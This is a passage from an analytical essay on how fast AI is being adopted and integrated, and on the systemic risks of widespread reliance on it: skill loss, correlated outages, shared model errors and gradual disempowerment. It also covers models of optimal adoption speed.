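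AI's lead over the computer is also smaller at work. In Bick and colleagues' comparison, 27 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs after two years, while 25 per cent used a computer after three. Almost all of AI's lead came from use outside work, where 34 per cent used AI and 5 per cent used a computer. The later series gives higher figures for AI, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports 45 per cent of workers in spring 2026. AI may therefore be pulling ahead at work too, but this is hard to confirm because the government did not ask about computers again until 1989, eight years after the IBM PC came out.

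### From adoption to integration

Everything so far concerns adoption, but premise 2 is about integration. Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on this kind of distinction in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use those products, and their diffusion through the productive parts of the economy, and each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

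An AI lab can release a better model every few months, and an employee can start using it the same day. An insurer that wants the model to settle claims must first put its records into a usable form, decide which cases still need a person, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator. Better models do little to shorten some of those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades, as they did when factories switched to electric power.

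*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls current adoption "widespread but shallow". Bick and colleagues estimate that only 1 to 7 per cent of American work hours involved generative AI in late 2024, although 45 per cent of working-age people used it. According to a summary published by Equitable Growth, AI is used by at least a fifth of workers in more than 80 per cent of occupations, but by at least half of workers for fewer than 3 per cent of job tasks. If organisations had rebuilt these jobs around AI, most people who do the same task would probably use it.

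Differences between countries also suggest that organisations set the pace of AI adoption. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries, and found that 43 per cent of American workers used AI at work, against 32 per cent of Europeans. Workers on both continents can use much the same chatbots. Differences in the workforce and in companies, including how much employers encouraged staff to use AI, accounted statistically for nearly all of the gap, though the study doesn't establish cause and effect.

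Epoch AI disagrees about the speed, though its evidence is mostly about use. It estimates that the amount of text processed per user may have grown more than tenfold in 2024, which suggests that people were giving AI more or longer tasks. It also notes that companies can plug a new model into software they already have. Customers who pay to use Anthropic's models through their own software move almost entirely to the newest one within two months. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor was harder. Still, Epoch AI lists the need for "massive complementary investments and organizational restructuring" among the things that could slow AI's spread.

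Productivity statistics offer a better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. If AI took decades to affect productivity, the effect should not be visible yet. *Mind the Gap* reports that European industries that adopted AI faster also had faster productivity growth after 2019. A ten-percentage-point rise in adoption was associated with 2 to 5 points of extra growth over the whole period. The same industries showed no clear difference in growth between 2015 and 2019, before the recent wave of AI, which makes it less likely that they were growing faster anyway. The American data show a similar association. Well-managed industries might both adopt AI early and grow quickly for other reasons, so the evidence is suggestive at best, but it does count against a very slow timetable.

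### What companies report

Integration happens mostly inside organisations, so surveys of companies should measure it better than surveys of individuals. However, the results of company surveys vary widely. *Mind the Gap* reports that 7 per cent of American companies used AI to produce goods or services in 2025. A survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reported by Stanford HAI, found that 88 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one business function that year.

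Survey wording explains part of the difference between adoption figures. In Europe, five times as many companies use AI for any business purpose as use it in production. Company size matters too. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that about 18 per cent of American companies had adopted AI by the end of 2025. But according to another survey in the same note, reported by TechInformed, 78 per cent of the labour force works for a company that has adopted it. The first figure counts a corner shop and a national bank equally, while the second gives far more weight to the bank because it employs more people. Neither figure shows how much of a company's work depends on AI.

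Agent use is a better sign of integration. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10 per cent of companies in the McKinsey survey had expanded agents beyond trials by 2025. Even in IT and knowledge management, where agents were most common, about two-thirds of respondents reported no use. Technology companies were further along, with 24 per cent using agents at scale for software engineering and 21 per cent for service operations.

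Those answers date from 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. The clearest sign of change is in software. In the first quarter of 2026, programmers and their tools uploaded changes to shared code 78 per cent more often than a year earlier, which Microsoft attributes to better AI coding tools. This figure measures activity and doesn't show how many companies have reorganised around agents, but the 2025 survey contains nothing comparable.

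Executives expect only a small rise in the share of companies using AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports forecasts that senior executives in seven countries made between May and July 2026. Over the next three years, a net 4 per cent of companies expect to go from using no AI to using some. In most countries, executives expected the share of companies using generative AI to fall and other uses, such as robotics and data processing, to grow. These forecasts are weak evidence about integration because they cover only whether a company uses AI at all, so a company that moves from one chatbot to a hundred agents would not change the total. Executives may also be bad at predicting a technology that changes every few months.

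Software is the best place to see what happens after adoption, because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Using those records, the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). Most of the gain disappeared before release. A likely reason is that people still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks, and these steps did not speed up as much as writing the code.

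This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, even though this industry should have been the easiest to change. Their opponents can answer that 30 per cent more releases is already a large effect for so young a technology, and that agents may soon take over reviewing and testing as well, which would make the obstacle temporary. The finding covers one industry at one moment, so it isn't enough to show which side is right.

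Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is also about output, which can hide dependence, as it did at the imaginary hospital. If a software company's releases rose by 30 per cent, its programmers might have forgotten how to work without AI, or they might have kept all their old skills in use. Evidence of slow economic gains therefore does not rule out fast integration.

The data support a narrower version of premise 2 than its supporters usually state. Americans started using generative AI faster than they started using computers, the internet or smartphones, and about as fast as families bought televisions in the early 1950s. It is unknown whether companies and governments are also reorganising around AI faster than they did around computers, partly because nobody in 1984 recorded how many offices had reorganised around the PC. The 2025 surveys suggest that most organisations had barely begun. Averages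 across the economy would hide any industry that reorganised early. If there is one, it is most likely software, whose products nearly every other industry uses.

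## How widespread reliance on AI creates risks no single product has

A programmer whose coding assistant fails for an afternoon can write the code by hand if they still know how. Premise 3 starts from the possibility that after a few years many people won't. Maintaining a method that nobody uses costs money, because staff have to practise it, managers have to retain people who understand it, and someone has to update the paper forms. Once an AI tool works reliably, this spending looks like waste, and cutting it saves an organisation money immediately. The tool's next failure will then do more harm, even though the tool itself is no worse.

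### The loss of skills and fallbacks

Some of the best measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Researchers can track a doctor's skill by how often the doctor finds at least one adenoma. When doctors find more adenomas, fewer patients later develop bowel cancer.

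*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes the design of a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI after its introduction with those from the three months before, covering 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres had AI, and in 22.4 per cent of their unaided examinations afterwards. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Because the examinations were not assigned at random, the fall could also have a cause other than AI, such as a change of season or a different mix of patients.

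A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a rough substitute for counting adenomas.

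| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last.

The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If they are right, the Polish result is the better guide to an outage, when doctors who normally have AI must suddenly work without it, and the Norwegian result, which is encouraging, is the better guide to a permanent withdrawal.

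It is also less conclusive than it looks. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. A loss as large as the Polish study's central estimate is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

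Outside medicine, much of the evidence comes from short experiments. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they lost access to it, although this depended more on how much they had kept thinking for themselves than on how often they asked. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review of several studies in which people did better while using generative AI but no better, and sometimes worse, after losing it.

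These experiments mostly concern people learning something new, and failing to learn a skill is different from losing one. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, cites a field study of customer-support staff that found a more durable benefit. After several months with an AI assistant, the staff kept working faster even when it went down, apparently because they had learned its methods.

Aviation has the longest record. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), pilots who rely on automation largely keep their ability to handle the controls, but they get worse at tracking the aircraft's situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. These are the skills they most need when the automation stops. The paper describes the field evidence for AI as a single contested study from Poland, and notes that research on earlier technologies mostly suggests the opposite.

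A hospital can lose its fallback even if nobody's skills decline, as the imaginary one did when its clerks retired and it didn't replace them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* calls this "capability debt", by analogy with technical debt, which programmers build up when they release code that somebody will have to repair later. A skills test wouldn't reveal this loss, because every clerk tested would pass.

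### Outages that arrive together

Correlated failure is the danger that many users will fail at once because they rely on the same component. When one hospital's AI goes down, for example, neighbouring hospitals cannot help if theirs has gone down too.

Suppose 100 hospitals each rely on an AI model that is down one day in 100. On average, one hospital is without AI each day. If the outages are independent, ten or more hospitals would lose AI on the same day about once in 36,000 years. If all 100 hospitals share one model, they would all lose it at once three to four days a year.

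In both cases, each hospital has 99 good days out of 100, so an inspector could not tell from one hospital's record which case applied. The total number of days lost across all the hospitals is also the same.

The obvious remedy is to divide the hospitals among several models. The table also includes a case in which each of ten independent models serves ten hospitals.

| Arrangement | Hospitals down on an average day | Chance that 10 or more are down | Chance that 50 or more are down |
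|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate models | 1 | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
| 10 models, 10 hospitals each | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 41 million |
| 1 shared model | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

With ten models instead of one, days when ten hospitals fail together become common, but days when half of the region's hospitals fail almost never happen. This is a great improvement if the region can cope with ten failures. If it can't, bad days happen ten times as often as with one model, though most are far milder.

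Real services fail, at least partly, more often than the example assumes. Wu's registry of AI outages covers January 2025 to October 2026. Disruptions that affected developers and lasted one to 24 hours total 887 hours for OpenAI and 838 for Anthropic, or roughly one hour in every 18 or 19. Many users could probably keep working during some of those hours, because a disruption can affect only part of a service.

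Outages have also become more noticeable. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports an analysis of days when Americans complained about a leading AI service more than ten times as often as usual. There were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, so most of the rise came from one provider.

Models from different companies may not fail independently either. Of the disruptions in Wu's registry that have a stated cause, 27 per cent began with a cloud provider the AI company relied on. Rival models that run in the same data centre can go down together. Customers would find this hard to check because 95 per cent of the AI companies' status reports gave no cause.

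On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within about half an hour. ChatGPT alone drew more than 340,000 reports on the tracking site Downdetector, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, and all three took until the afternoon to recover fully. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that all three going down at once is unusual. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and SpaceX traced Grok's failure to a computing centre in Memphis. IBTimes Australia found that none of the companies had publicly explained the timing in detail.

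The timing could be a coincidence. Disruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic as frequent as those in Wu's registry would overlap for about 25 hours a year even if they were unrelated. But few of those overlaps would involve failures this large that began this close together. Another possible link is that people who lose one service switch to its rivals and overload them. In that case, a hospital with a contract for a backup model might find it overloaded just when the hospital needed it.

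Cursor, a coding tool that runs on models from several companies, also had problems that day and attributed them to the failures of Claude and Grok. Even a customer who had tested Cursor thoroughly and found nothing wrong would have lost the use of it that morning.

Complaints about an outage show that people noticed it, but they don't measure how much work was lost. Wu measured lost work among people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The blockchain records each new trading program and every trade by existing ones, so Wu could check whether either slowed down when AI services failed. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders who released a new program fell to 67 per cent of its usual level. Two days later it was 66 per cent, and on the third day it appeared to rebound. Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent below normal,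 with a margin of error from almost nothing to 31 per cent. The same people's releases of other kinds of program did not show a similar fall.

Trading itself hardly changed while AI services were down. Existing programs kept exploiting price differences between exchanges, making 99 per cent as many of these trades as usual. The traders used AI to write their programs, but the programs did not call an AI model before each trade, because a model takes seconds to respond and the trade has to happen in milliseconds.

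These traders are a small and unusual group, but the contrast applies elsewhere. An outage delays work at an organisation that uses AI to build things, but it halts operations at one that uses AI to run them. The imaginary hospital's agents call a model at every step of a claim, so an eight-hour outage would stop claims processing for that whole time. Most adoption surveys do not separate the two kinds of use.

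### The same mistake in many places

Users of a shared model can also make the same mistakes while it is running normally. Suppose an applicant applies to ten employers, and each employer's screening software wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and give it the same information, one good applicant in ten is rejected by all of them, even though each employer's error rate is still 10 per cent.

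Employers can lose out as well, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than their own recruiters. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, companies take turns hiring from the same pool of candidates. If two companies use the same algorithm, the second chooses from the remaining candidates using the same ranking, and has no way to notice its mistakes. Its own recruiter would have made different mistakes and might have spotted a good candidate the algorithm underrated. Each company can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together can end up with worse employees than if neither had used it. The result shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

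Buying from different suppliers may help less than employers hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

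Financial regulators worry about reliance on similar AI models because investors who make the same mistake can move prices. If many funds use similar models and all sell at once, the price falls, which may trigger more selling. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the regulators of the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make markets move together. It also warned about reliance on a small number of suppliers. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee added that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and misprice credit. Both bodies described these as possibilities to monitor.

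Cheaper programming might instead make markets more varied. Wu counted 914 blockchain addresses that traded on price differences between exchanges in the last quarter of 2024, and 3,749 in the third quarter of 2026. The share of these trades made by the 50 most active addresses fell from 80 to 50 per cent. This is consistent with AI coding tools letting more people in, but does not prove it. Having more traders protects markets only if their programs react differently in a crisis, and people who wrote them with the same few AI assistants may have received the same advice.

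### Gradual disempowerment

An outage ends, and people can find and correct a shared error. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a kind of dependence on AI that could deepen for decades even if every system did its job.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people can vote, protest and choose what to buy. Another part, the researchers argue, is that these systems cannot run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A company needs workers, so it has to offer wages they will accept. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives it a reason to keep its population healthy, educated and fairly content. It also has to worry that soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a song or political idea spreads only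 if people take it up and pass it on.

AI reduces institutions' need for people as it takes over their work. A company with AI workers and managers has less reason to care what human workers want. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on wage earners, and one with automated police and officials depends less on anyone's consent. Culture could also drift if AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and increasingly produce it for one another.

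Competition makes it hard to limit reliance on AI. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and a country that protects human jobs may fall behind its neighbours. The risk is structural in the sense that it would be almost unchanged if one company refused to hand decisions to AI.

The effects can then spread from one system to another. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend some of the money lobbying for laws that favour them. A government that depends on those companies for revenue has a reason to agree, and AI-generated media can make the new arrangement seem normal to voters. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could eventually lose the power to command resources or influence decisions, and then be unable to meet even their basic needs.

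The closest real comparison is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded by income from oil or other resources instead of taxes on its people's work. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil income on public services and jobs for citizens. These two monarchies better illustrate how a government can keep its people comfortable while giving them little say in how they are governed.

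Norway fits the argument less well. It has a lot of oil and has remained one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. This suggests that institutions can survive a windfall if they are already in place. But Norway's government still needs people to work, pay tax and serve in the army, so its example does not show what would happen to a government that needed none of those things.

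*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* rejects the view, held by some people, that ownership will protect humanity when labour no longer can. On this view, people who own companies, land and machines can live on the proceeds, much as retired people live on savings and pensions today. Retired people are a good example for the optimists because they do little paid work, yet democracies still spend a large share of their budgets on them, partly because they vote.

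The reply is that the value of ownership depends on how willing courts and police are to enforce it. A government that robbed retired people today would anger nearly everyone, because workers have retired parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work mattered, owners would have to rely on a state that no longer needed them. People who own nothing would be worse off from the start, since they would receive a share of the proceeds only through taxes or charity.

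*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form through which AI agents could hold assets, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It also argues that governments can tax what AI agents own and redistribute the revenue to people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this avoids the problem. If people use the state to restrain an economy that no longer needs them, they depend more heavily on the state and will be worse off if it also stops serving them. *Position* raises a similar worry and urges governments to pass the tax while they still have a reason to care about their citizens.

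Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it implausible that society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, as it does in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, where every feedback loop makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, often before the harm arrives, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money early. This is a fair criticism of a scenario that extends present trends, but it offers limited comfort because Jedlička also expects that the conflict could be among the most serious disruptions that AI brings.

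Much of the disagreement is about whether people could still reverse course after handing over the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. People already delegate decisions to doctors, civil servants and fund managers while keeping the power to replace them, so dependence alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. Having a vote doesn't rule it out either, because a parliament that voted to dismiss its automated tax office would still need somebody else who could collect the taxes.

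### The evidence on young workers

The scenario's first step, a falling need for human work, should eventually show up in employment figures. It makes sense to look at young people first, because employers can stop hiring beginners more easily than dismiss experienced staff. Evidence on this came from three countries in 2026, and the findings conflict.

The largest gap appears in the American evidence, where Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19 per cent below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young people there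 had more trouble finding work in jobs with little exposure to AI as well, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

The Canadian finding is a reason for caution about the other two, because a weak job market can hurt beginners everywhere for reasons unrelated to AI. The American and French results partly account for this because they compare jobs exposed to AI with other jobs. But exposed jobs may differ in other ways, for example if software companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. The three results are also consistent with AI having had a modest effect so far, one that falls mainly on new recruits and varies between countries.

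The economy is still far from being able to do without its workers. Current evidence is a weak guide to what will happen once AI agents improve and more companies reorganise around them, but anyone who claims that the replacement of workers is already far advanced has to explain why total employment has held up.

Widespread reliance on AI can leave companies without a fallback. A company that hires no junior programmers this year because it uses AI instead will have fewer senior ones in ten years, and it won't notice the shortage until then. If its rivals have done the same, it won't be able to recruit senior programmers from elsewhere.

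### What product tests can detect

A regulator who tested the imaginary hospital's claims software could learn how often it makes mistakes, whether it treats some patients unfairly, and how many hours a year it is down. The regulator could also ask the maker which model the software runs on, and could require a trial like the Norwegian one to see whether staff get worse at their jobs after using it.

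To find out how many other hospitals rely on the same model, the regulator would need a list of which hospitals use which models. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to keep a similar register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Such registers can show that many firms depend on one supplier, provided they also cover the suppliers' own suppliers. Cursor's customers, for example, would have needed to know that Cursor relied on Claude and Grok.

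A regulator could find shared errors more easily by giving every product the same test cases and keeping the individual answers as well as the overall scores. The individual answers would show which products fail on the same patients or applicants. Two products that are each 90 per cent accurate are much safer together if they are wrong about different people.

None of these checks would detect gradual disempowerment. Uuk and colleagues observe that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up over time. Every product could pass its test while a government came to need its citizens a little less each year. Detecting that would require other measures, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages or the number of public decisions that an official still has the time and authority to overrule.

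Even a complete register would not show whether the hospital could manage without its software. Its managers might believe it could because they still have a written procedure for submitting claims by hand. To find out, the regulator would have to ask the hospital to switch the software off for a day and follow that procedure.

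## Why the speed of adoption could add to the risk

Speed adds to the risk only if something happens in the extra years of a slower adoption that leaves people better off. Otherwise, a hospital that took thirty years to hand its insurance claims to AI agents could end up with as few people who can prepare a claim by hand as a hospital that took three. Slow adoption can also end with three hundred hospitals using the same model.

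Premise 4 suggests that people might discover a harm before they depend on the technology, or use the time to prepare for a harm they already know about.

Society may need time to learn about a problem or time to adjust to it, and either can matter without the other. If doctors knew from the start that AI would erode their skills, but a good retraining programme took five years to set up, they would still need those five years. If a scheduling agent had a hidden fault that an engineer could fix in an afternoon, the hospital would need time only to find it. Research helps with learning, but adjustment also requires somebody to start preparing.

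### Cultural lag

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the name "cultural lag" to the idea that society adjusts too slowly to its machines. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), a history of Ogburn's theory, explains that a lag occurs when one of two connected parts of a culture changes earlier or more than the other, so that they fit together less well than before. Ogburn thought that in modern societies technology usually changed first, and laws, customs and family life followed.

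Ogburn's most detailed case was industrial accidents. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue a negligent employer. Factories and railways made accidents common, but American courts let employers off if the worker had been partly careless, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if the danger was an ordinary part of the job. Ogburn judged that the country needed automatic compensation by sometime between 1850 and 1870. Most states didn't pass laws requiring it until the 1910s, about half a century later.

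This case supports the adjustment claim less than it seems. Germany introduced workers' compensation in the 1880s, so Americans had a working model for about thirty years before they copied it. Ogburn attributed part of the delay to politics, because the laws protected one class but needed the support of the whole society. If factories had spread half as fast, the same opposition might have lasted longer, since slower adoption helps with adjustment only if people use the extra time to adjust.

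Ogburn also thought that some delays were useful. In 1937 he argued that the interval between a technology's first development and its full use left time for study and planning. He and a colleague estimated that a typical invention took 33 years to go from its origin to being ready for sale. For chatbots, the interval was five years if counted from the transformer design of 2017 to the release of ChatGPT, but longer if counted from the first chatbots in the 1960s. In 1933, a presidential committee that Ogburn directed had recommended that the country slow down the changes that came too rapidly and speed up those that lagged.

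The main criticism of cultural lag is that nobody can measure a lag without first deciding what the right adjustment would be. Ogburn's starting date depends on a judgement that accidents were by then numerous enough to justify compensation, and many employers of the time would have disagreed. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of why the idea stayed popular, argues that it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, also objects to the theory's causal explanations, measurements and selection of cases.

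This is a good reason to distrust claims that the law is twenty years behind AI. The twenty years is not a measured figure. Premise 4 doesn't need such claims because it can rely on specific ones. For example, a medical school that changed its curriculum today would wait years for the first graduates taught under it.

### The pacing problem

Lawyers have a narrower version of the same idea. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), law professor Gary Marchant describes a "pacing problem", in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". According to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, this leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others with no meaningful oversight. At the imaginary hospital, a law that assumed a doctor had read every file would become obsolete once doctors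 signed summaries. Dealings between the hospital's agents and the insurers' systems might not come under any law.

*The Growing Gap* attributes the gap between technology and the law to gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulation and slow courts, as well as to the speed of technological change. A government could therefore narrow the gap by speeding up its own work, without slowing the technology.

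Some of the gap may also be deliberate and sensible. *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, from the American Academy of Actuaries, points out that regulators need time to gather information. If they write rules too early, the rules can be too strict or too weak, and the effort is wasted if the technology soon fades. The paper also attributes the gap to less defensible causes, some of them in the regulatory process and the regulators themselves.

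A regulator who waits for more information does little harm if companies can still change course once the rules are in place. The danger is that companies will make commitments in the meantime that they cannot undo. The length of the delay therefore doesn't show whether a society is adopting a technology too fast.

### A two-period example

Suppose that a country can adopt a technology across its whole economy, and that full adoption yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20 per cent chance that the technology also does harm of 40 per period, and nobody will know whether it does until the end of the first period. The units could be billions of dollars or thousands of lives, and benefits count equally in both periods.

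While nobody knows, a period of full use is worth 2 on average (the benefit of 10 minus 20 per cent of 40).

If the country can undo adoption, it should adopt at once. It gets 2 on average in the first period. In the second, it keeps the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 80 per cent of 10, or 8. The total is 10, compared with 8 if the country waits, because it then gets nothing in the first period.

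If the country cannot undo adoption, waiting becomes the better choice. Adopting at once is worth 2 in each period, or 4 altogether, because the country has to keep the technology even if it proves harmful. Waiting is still worth 8. Economists call the difference of 4 an option value because it comes from keeping a choice open.

Waiting can be the right decision on average and still look like a mistake most of the time. Four times out of five, the technology is safe and the country that waited has given up 10 for nothing. In the remaining case, it has avoided a net loss of 60.

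All this assumes that people will discover the harm whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they can learn about it only through use, they learn nothing by waiting. The country then starts the second period facing the same gamble with one period left, so waiting is worth only 2.

A trial can then do much better. Suppose that the country adopts the technology in a tenth of its economy, that this is enough to reveal any harm, and that this tenth can never abandon it. The trial has an expected value of 0.2 in the first period. In the second, the 80 per cent chance of expanding to full adoption adds 8, and the 20 per cent chance of being stuck with a tenth of the net harm subtracts 0.6, for a total of 7.6.

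| How people learn of the harm | Can the country undo adoption? | Adopt at once | Wait | Trial on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With time | Yes | 10 | 8 | 8.2 |
| With time | No | 4 | 8 | 7.6 |
| Only through use | Yes | 10 | 2 | 8.2 |
| Only through use | No | 4 | 2 | 7.6 |

With these numbers, immediate adoption is best whenever the country can undo it. Waiting is best only if the country cannot undo adoption and the harm becomes apparent with time. The effect of speed therefore depends on whether the country can undo adoption and how people learn about the harm. A country that doesn't know which row applies has good reason to choose the trial, because it is never more than 1.8 below the best option. But this assumes that a trial in a tenth of the economy is enough to reveal the harm.

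The same numbers can illustrate adjustment. Suppose everyone knows from the start that the technology will do harm of 40 per period until the country has safeguards, which take one period to build. If the country adopts the technology at once while building them, it loses 30 in the first period and gains 10 in the second. If it waits until they are built, it avoids the loss and still gains 10 in the second period. But if nobody starts on the safeguards until the harm begins, as more or less happened with American industrial accidents, a country that waits still loses 30 when it adopts the technology in the second period.

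### When knowledge comes with time

The model by Acemoglu and Lensman is a much richer version of the case in which people learn with time and may be unable to go back. Each of the economy's many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. A "disaster", in which the new technology turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors, may come at an unknown time. Each year without one makes people a little more confident that it never will.

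If the disaster happens, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage. Some of these sectors can return to the old technology, and the others are stuck with the new one. The model includes a probability that each sector is stuck, but not what would cause it.

A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds an expected loss. To find the expected loss, Acemoglu and Lensman multiply four things:

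- the current probability that there will ever be a disaster
- the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if there is one
- the probability that the sector would be stuck
- the total future loss from being stuck.

In the numerical example, the first three probabilities start at 20 per cent, 5 per cent and 50 per cent, so a sector that adopts has about a 0.5 per cent chance each year of getting stuck. The damage would be between one and five times what the sector produces. Even in the least dangerous sector, getting stuck would cost the equivalent of 50 years' output at today's level. The expected loss each year is therefore about a quarter of a year's output, which is large for a technology that starts out no better than the old one.

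As years pass without serious harm, the expected loss from adopting the new technology shrinks and the gain grows, so sectors should switch one after another. Adoption should start slowly and speed up later, reaching every sector in about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's.

In the model, each sector switches completely on a single date. Adoption across the economy is gradual because sectors that could suffer more damage switch later. If all sectors were identical, the best policy would be to wait and then adopt everywhere at once. The model therefore supports starting with the least dangerous uses, but gives no reason to introduce the technology slowly within each sector.

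The 40-year figure also depends on the assumption that the two technologies begin equally productive, so waiting in the early years loses almost no output. If the new one began 30 per cent more productive, then under the same formula a few of the safest sectors would adopt it at once and the last would adopt it after about 33 years, instead of about 43. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the right values, so the example is better evidence that slow adoption can be optimal than that AI adoption should take decades.

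In their model, a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. If the new technology's advantage grows by 1.8 percentage points a year instead of 0.6, full adoption should take almost 60 years. This is partly because they assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, just as better AI could produce more persuasive disinformation. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay matters less. The formula implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but that the most dangerous sectors should wait longer.

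The result depends on the assumption that damage grows with capability. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman assume instead that the damage is fixed. Faster improvement then calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. They also show that the original result reverses if the damage is smaller than the benefit. They argue that many of the feared dangers of AI would grow with its capabilities. That is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, but less obviously true of outages or lost skills. A better model may go down less often, though each outage could do more harm if people rely on it more.

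The same assumption matters in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), which models how a society should divide its researchers between two technologies. In the model, society can sometimes do best by putting more researchers on a leading technology that may be harmful, because its benefits may come to outweigh the harm. In the main version, the harm stays the same size as the technology improves.

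Acemoglu and Lensman also find that unregulated companies adopt new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may adopt it in the wrong order too. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy, so one of the most dangerous uses might come first.

### When knowledge comes only from use

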